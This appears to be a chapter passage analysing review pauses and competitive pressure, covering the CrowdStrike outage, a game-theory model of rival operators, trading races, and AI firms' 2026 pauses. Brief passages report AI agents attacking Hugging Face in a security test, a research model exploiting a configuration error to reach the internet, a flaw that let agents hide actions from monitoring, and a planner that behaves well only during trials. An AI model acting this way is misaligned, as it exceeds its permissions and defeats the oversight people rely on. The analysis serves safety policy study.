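### Trying the plan on a few cases

When a plan consists of many similar cases, such as updating computers or changing prices in a chain of shops, the operator can carry it out in a few cases first and extend it to the rest if the results are good. Software engineers call this a canary release. If a flawed plan would lose 300 across all cases, trying it on 5% of them puts only 15 at risk, and a sound plan starts to earn something during the trial.

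The number of cases the trial needs depends on how often the flaw does harm. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the operator needs about 30 cases if the flaw affects one case in 10, about 300 if it affects one in 100, and about 3,000 if it affects one in 1,000. If the harm takes a year to appear, the operator must wait a year to see it, however many cases the trial includes. The trial cases must also resemble the remaining cases. Customers who volunteer for early releases, for example, may have newer equipment or more skilled staff than other customers.

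The security company CrowdStrike learned the value of such trials in July 2024. Its software runs on customers' computers to detect attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new versions of the software first to its own machines, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But threat-response content, the data used to detect new kinds of attack, did not go through these stages. CrowdStrike designed it to respond to changing threats at "operational speed". Attackers created the pressure to release it quickly, since customers may be poorly protected against a new technique until the content arrives.

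At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released new content that made Windows computers crash. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why. In February, the company had introduced a type of content with 21 fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied values for only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch, because the tests and the first four releases accepted any value in the last field, so the software never had to look it up. One of the new items in July required a particular value in that field, so the software tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

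CrowdStrike had run checks before the release. Its automated tests used a fixed set of 12 cases, none of which required a particular value in the last field. A separate program that validated new content wrongly assumed that the software would supply all 21 values. The company also relied on the success of the earlier releases, which had never used the faulty part. These checks were written in advance and missed a case that nobody had thought to try.

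CrowdStrike withdrew the content after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the computers that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of its Windows installations were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, close to the normal level. An operator that counts on undoing a mistake should therefore measure how long repairs take, which may be far longer than withdrawing the cause.

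A small first release would almost certainly have exposed this flaw, because the computers crashed the next time Windows reported a certain kind of routine communication between programs. If 1% of the machines had received the content an hour before the others, the remaining 99% could have avoided crashing, though they would have started detecting a new kind of attack an hour later. The case is much weaker evidence that a small first release would expose flaws that cause damage slowly or rarely.

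CrowdStrike then introduced staged releases for threat-response content too. New content goes to a canary group and then to successively larger groups. The company waits after each step to collect data and withdraws the content if problems appear. Customers can choose when and where to install it. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists the extra release stages as complete by 6 August, 18 days after the failure. The company also made its other checks stricter. Threat-response content had not previously gone through the same tests and reviews as software updates, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

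The speed of the change suggests that staging had been feasible all along. But customers now wait longer for protection, and whether that wait is too long depends on how quickly attackers adopt a new technique.

Many AI-generated plans can't use this design. Building 1% of a factory wouldn't show whether the whole factory would make money, although a small trial can answer a narrower question. Like any early stage, this design would also fail to catch an AI planner that behaves well only during trials.

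### Which design suits which pressure

| Design | A rival may act first | The window may close | Early steps may reveal the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible steps first | Helps, because fewer reviews are needed | Helps for the same reason | Helps only if the informative steps are not also the revealing ones |
| Review during execution | Helps most, except with irreversible steps | Helps on average, but one objection can use up the spare time | Helps, because others have less time to respond |
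| Rules set in advance | Helps only if the rules are ready before the race starts | Helps most when the window has not opened yet | Helps, because the preparation can stay private |
| Small share of cases first | Secures some cases early but delays the rest | May leave the full release too late | Hurts, because rivals see the plan while most of it is still to come |

These designs work better in combination. In the earlier four-stage example, a 16-day window forced the operator to drop one of the three reviews, and keeping the best two made the plan worth 65.8. If the operator instead runs the first review alongside stage 2, which is easy to undo, and stops work only for the other two, the plan still takes 16 days but keeps all three reviews. It is then worth 67.0, close to the 67.8 of the 18-day version.

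The engineers could also replace the last review with rules they write beforehand, which would give a rival less time to respond if stage 3 reveals the plan. If the rules detect 60% of the remaining flaws, the plan is worth 66.2 and takes 14 days. But a result the rules don't cover would still require a two-day review, when the rival has the most to gain from the delay.

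## Rules that slow every competitor at once

An operator that pauses does not fall behind rivals that have to pause for just as long. Competitors might therefore agree to wait together, or a government might make them. Whether an agreement is enough depends largely on how much of the damage from a flawed plan each competitor would bear itself.

### Two operators and one prize

Suppose two operators carry out plans like the one in the running example. Whoever finishes first takes the whole prize, and the other gets nothing for the 20 it spent. If both pause or neither does, they tie and a coin toss decides the winner. If only one pauses, the other wins.

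Without rivals, a plan with a pause was worth 64.8 if the review found 80% of flaws. When both operators pause, each therefore expects 0.5 × 64.8 − 0.5 × 20 = 22.4. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one operator, first if it bears the whole loss of 300 from a flawed plan, then if it bears only 100 and others bear the rest.

| | Operator bears 300 | Operator bears 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 22.4 | 26.4 |
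| It skips and the rival pauses | 20 | 60 |
| Both skip | 0 | 20 |
| It pauses and the rival skips | −20 | −20 |

An operator that bears the whole loss should do whatever its rival does. If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 22.4 and skipping is worth only 20. If the rival skips, skipping is worth 0 and pausing loses 20. Each operator therefore needs assurance that the other will pause. An agreement to pause doesn't need a penalty, because neither operator gains by breaking it while the other keeps it.

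Each operator needs a great deal of assurance that its rival will pause. If the chance that the rival pauses is p, pausing is worth 22.4p − 20(1 − p) and skipping is worth 20p, so pausing is better only when p is above 89%. Trust can work only if the review also finds at least 71% of flaws. If it finds only 20%, each operator gets 5.6 when both pause, but an operator that skips while its rival pauses still gets 20, so skipping is better even for an operator that is sure its rival will pause.

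An operator that bears only 100 of the loss does better by skipping the pause, whatever its rival does. It gets 60 instead of 26.4 if the rival pauses, and 20 instead of −20 if the rival skips. But if both skip, each gets 20, when each would have got 26.4 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. A promise to pause won't hold, because either operator gains 33.6 by breaking it while the other keeps it. The people who bear the other 200 have more at stake than the operators but no say in the decision. Their expected loss is 40 when both operators skip and 8 when both pause.

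### Making operators pay for the damage

One remedy is liability, which makes operators compensate the people they harm. In the example, mutual pausing becomes stable only when each operator is liable for at least 287 of the 300 in damage, and even then an operator needs almost complete trust that its rival will pause too. If operators were liable for half of the damage, skipping the pause would still be their best choice.

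Liability works somewhat better if it depends on fault. Suppose an operator that held a proper review bears only 100 when the review misses a flaw, while one that skipped the review bears all 300. If both pause, each then gets 26.4, against 20 for skipping alone, and an operator needs to be only 76% sure that its rival will pause, instead of 89%. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, favours this kind of liability for AI developers. In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says they should answer for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that complying with regulations should not protect them.

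Both men think liability alone is not enough, and the example suggests one reason, which is that an operator can't pay more than it owns. If it would go bankrupt after paying 250, it is better off skipping the review under either form of liability. The people harmed must also discover the damage and prove who caused it, which is difficult if the harm takes years to appear.

A regulator can instead fine operators for skipping a review, even if no one has been harmed. For an operator that bears 100, the expected fine must exceed 40 to make pausing the better choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors find only half of the skipped reviews, the fine itself must exceed 80.

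### Races between trading firms

Financial exchanges are the best-measured example of competitors trapped in a race for speed. When a share's price changes on one exchange, offers on other exchanges are briefly out of date. In what is called latency arbitrage, a fast firm accepts an old offer before the firm that made it can cancel. These firms all see the same public news and compete only to react first, unlike Kyle's insider, who profits from private information.

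Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, measured these races using nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from 2015. The messages include failed orders, which ordinary trading records leave out, so they show who tried and lost as well as who won. For each of the 100 largest companies, the researchers found an average of 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner typically beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. These races accounted for about 22% of the trading volume in those shares.

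An average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races add up to around $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. They extrapolated that figure from one exchange in one autumn. Other investors pay for the races, because firms that offer to trade must charge more to cover the losses on their outdated offers. The six most active firms won 82% of the races.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the race for speed among trading firms as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm has to buy faster equipment to protect itself but none gets ahead when they all do. The comparison with pauses to review AI-generated plans is incomplete, because the trading firms waste money, whereas a hurried operator skips a check that might prevent a disaster.

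Cramton, Budish and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose to remove the reward for tiny differences in speed. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then execute them together in a single-price auction. A lead of five millionths of a second would then matter only if news arrived in the last five millionths of a second before an auction, about one time in 20,000. Firms that reacted within the same interval would have to compete on price.

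Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would cut the gap between buying and selling prices, a measure of investors' trading costs, by 17%. They calculated this from the profits in the races and did not observe an exchange that had switched to auctions. Budish, one of the coauthors, helped design the auction remedy, so an independent trial would be valuable.

The same idea could protect review pauses where one body awards the prize. If the government gives the factory subsidy to the first acceptable applicant, every applicant has a reason to skip its review. If the government instead compares all applications at the end of each quarter, a two-day review makes an applicant miss the round only if it would otherwise have been ready in the last two days, roughly a 2% chance. The government can also choose the soundest plan. But nobody can arrange such rounds for a new market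 that goes to whichever company gets there first.

Exchanges have also tried speed bumps, which briefly delay orders. If an exchange delays every order equally, the fastest firm still arrives first, so a speed bump ends the race only if it gives some traders, such as those cancelling old offers, a head start. The choice of who waits can be worth a lot of money. *Liquid Speed* (2019) cites a warning by Brolley and Cimon that exchanges may design speed bumps for their own profit, and the most profitable design may not end the race. Regulators have had to rule on several proposals, but Aquilina and colleagues found no broad consensus among regulators on what to do.

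An equal delay is more useful for operators than for traders. The two operators are still equally likely to win the race, but the delay gives both time to check their plans before either can finish.

### Halts that traders can see coming

A circuit breaker stops trading when prices move too far, to give people time to think. China introduced one on 4 January 2016. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, rose or fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if the change reached 7%.

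China's stock market circuit breaker halted trading shortly after one in the afternoon on its first day, and prices plunged again when trading resumed, according to CFA Institute's *China’s Circuit Breaker* (2016). The second limit then closed the market. The same thing happened on 7 January, which became the shortest trading day in the market's history, according to Inquirer Business' *Circuit breakers in the market* (2016). China then suspended the rule.

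The halt may have caused some of the haste it was supposed to prevent. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) describes the position of a shareholder as the index begins to fall. She knows she may soon be unable to sell, so she wants to sell at once. If many shareholders do the same, they push the index down to the limit that triggers a halt. After the first halt, the index had only two more percentage points to fall before the market closed for the day, which gave shareholders even more reason to hurry.

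Two days of trading can't show how large this effect was. A survey published just before the first crash indicated that Chinese manufacturing had shrunk for a tenth month, so prices might have fallen as far without the rule. A better test would compare falls of similar size in markets with and without a circuit breaker, and measure how quickly people sold as the limit came closer.

Whether a review pause gives operators a reason to rush depends on what triggers it. If a rule requires a review once an operator has spent 150, the operator has a reason to do as much risky work as possible before it reaches that amount. If the rule requires a review before the builders pour any concrete, working faster does not avoid it, but operators could still hurry to pour concrete between the day a government announces the rule and the day it takes effect.

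### AI developers' own pauses

AI companies have recently paused some of their work and asked for rules that would make their competitors do the same. These pauses apply to training and releasing AI models, not to executing particular plans. They are evidence about whether competitors will commit to waiting, but little evidence of how many flaws a review would find in an AI-generated plan.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). An operator in the example would behave the same way if it did not trust its rival. A company can pause without being overtaken only if its lead is longer than the pause.

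OpenAI nevertheless paused twice in the following months without waiting for its competitors. In July, a large group of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a security test. In August, OpenAI said it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It paused again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after using teams of agents to look for other ways out and fixing the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

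The game can account for pauses like these, because an incident raises the estimated chance of a flaw. Once that chance passes 30%, an operator that bears the whole loss should pause even if its rival doesn't, since going ahead is worth less than the −20 it gets by losing the race. For an operator that bears a loss of only 100, the chance has to pass 60%. Competition may therefore allow pauses after a visible failure while discouraging the routine pauses that could prevent one. OpenAI may also have feared new regulation or lost customers, which would have made continuing look even worse.

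In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Amodei's two reasons were the Hugging Face attack and the growing use of AI to build more capable AI (recursive self-improvement). He proposed that each company admit independent evaluators with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that governments seek agreement worldwide. Of these proposals, Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators.

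The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But the essay calling for it contained no timetable, limit on computing power or common measure of how much each company should slow down (Diario TI, *Dario Amodei advierte sobre los riesgos de la IA*). Endorsing the essay therefore committed the other companies to very little. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that any leading company could in theory have slowed down by itself at any time, and names competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to doing so together.

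Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that by December the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but there were no new laws and no real enforcement. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation, including compulsory audits and "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one. Amodei argued that only a law could make every company comply.

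Anthropic also took some steps alone. It adopted a 14-day waiting period and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no incident prompted the training delay, which let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. This is better evidence than OpenAI's pauses that a company will sometimes wait as a precaution while its rivals are free to continue.

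Anthropic chose to wait 14 days, less than a quarter of the wait it wants the law to require. The game would lead us to expect this from a company willing to accept a long pause if its rivals had to as well. But Amodei said the 14 days might increase, so Anthropic may simply be trying out an unfamiliar rule.

It is hard to say how much Anthropic gave up. Smaller-scale research continued and made up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that the company released two new models on 9 November, three weeks before announcing the delay. It also describes a longer pause, from February to June, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model. Amodei later wrote that this pause had probably used up much of a several-month lead. If so, Anthropic paused when it was ahead, as its February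 policy allowed, and had less of a lead left for its next pause.

### Checking that a rival has paused

Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic could confirm the delay, because outsiders saw neither the original date nor the start of training. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the 14-day wait. Tech Trenches still believes that the company delayed something, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. Liability can therefore make a promise more believable as well as discourage harm.

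Besides checking the date of a review pause, embedded evaluators could find out whether anyone examined the results and had the power to stop the plan. Amodei compares these evaluators with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and considers them the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. But thezvi reports that companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

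One-time access is also not enough. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. In the London study, Aquilina and colleagues could see the losing orders only because the law let them request the data from the exchange. A regulator that relied on voluntary disclosure might never have learned how common the races were.

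Fast verification can sometimes replace penalties. If an operator learns that its rival has skipped the pause while there is still time to do the same, it skips too, and each again has an even chance of winning the race. For operators that bear only 100, the first to skip then gets 20 instead of 60. That is less than the 26.4 each gets when both pause, so neither has a reason to skip first.

This requires a report to arrive before the pause ends. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October. The pause was voluntary, so OpenAI was free to end it, but a competitor that had paused alongside it could have waited alone for 22 days. A report that late would miss a 14-day pause entirely, but would leave more than five weeks to respond during a 60-day pause. Longer pauses are therefore easier to police, regardless of what a review finds in the extra time. A two-day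 review in the middle of a plan would need almost immediate reporting.

### Rivals outside the rule

A rule rarely covers every competitor, so when it makes both operators pause, an outsider may use the delay to take the prize. Each operator still prefers the rule to a race in which both skip the pause, as long as the outsider's chance of winning is below the limit found earlier for a single operator. That limit is 53% if the operator bears the whole loss and 14% if it bears only 100.

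Other people benefit from the rule unless the outsider is certain to win, provided the outsider's plan is no more dangerous than the operators' own. They expect to lose 40 without the rule, but with it they lose 40 only if the outsider wins and 8 otherwise. Companies that bear little of the damage will therefore complain that foreign competition makes the rule pointless when the outsider's chance of winning is still far too low to make it pointless for the public. Their complaint is stronger if the outsider is more reckless or would use the prize against other countries.

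Amodei emphasizes the second concern. He opposes a slowdown that would let China overtake the United States and its allies, and supports restrictions on advanced chips and stronger protection against the theft of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In the example, such measures lower the chance that the outsider wins during the pause, but they might also make it harder to reach the agreement with China that he also wants. Diario TI reports that he considers a worldwide pause difficult to verify and unlikely soon, so he suggests narrower agreements, such as bans on especially dangerous uses.

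For most AI-generated plans, the competitor outside the rule is more likely to be an ordinary company in another country or industry. A government can cover some of these companies by applying the rule to anyone who sells in its market, wherever they carried out the plan.

### Plans that don't need a pause

A rule that slows everyone also slows people whose plans are harmless. *Latency-Aware Resource Allocation over Heterogeneous Networks* (2026) makes this point about one remedy for races in electronic markets. The remedy reduces the gain from being early but imposes an artificial delay on all participants.

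Suppose each compulsory pause costs an operator 5 in delay and paperwork. The good review is worth 44.8 for the plan in the running example, so the rule produces a net gain of 39.8. For the easily reversed software change considered earlier, the review is worth only 1.6, so the rule produces a net loss of 3.4. A rule that covers both kinds of plan does more good than harm only if at least 8% of the plans are dangerous.

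Fixed costs matter most for small plans. If a plan has a tenth of the gains and losses in the running example, reviewing it is worth 4.48, slightly less than the 5 it costs. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, raises a similar objection to Amodei's proposals, which he calls "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. His reason is that large AI companies can absorb fixed costs that would burden the many small, specialised models used in business. But as Ya Libnan notes, safety advocates have long warned that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and modify them.

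The example supports exempting plans that can do little damage, whoever carries them out, rather than exempting small companies. A regulator could require a pause only before irreversible steps whose possible loss, including loss to other people, exceeds a set amount. Someone would have to estimate that loss, and Waghmare and Sufi's work on labelling AI tools suggests that first estimates can be too low. Operators would also have a reason to split a large plan into smaller ones that each fall below the limit, so the regulator would need to count related plans together.
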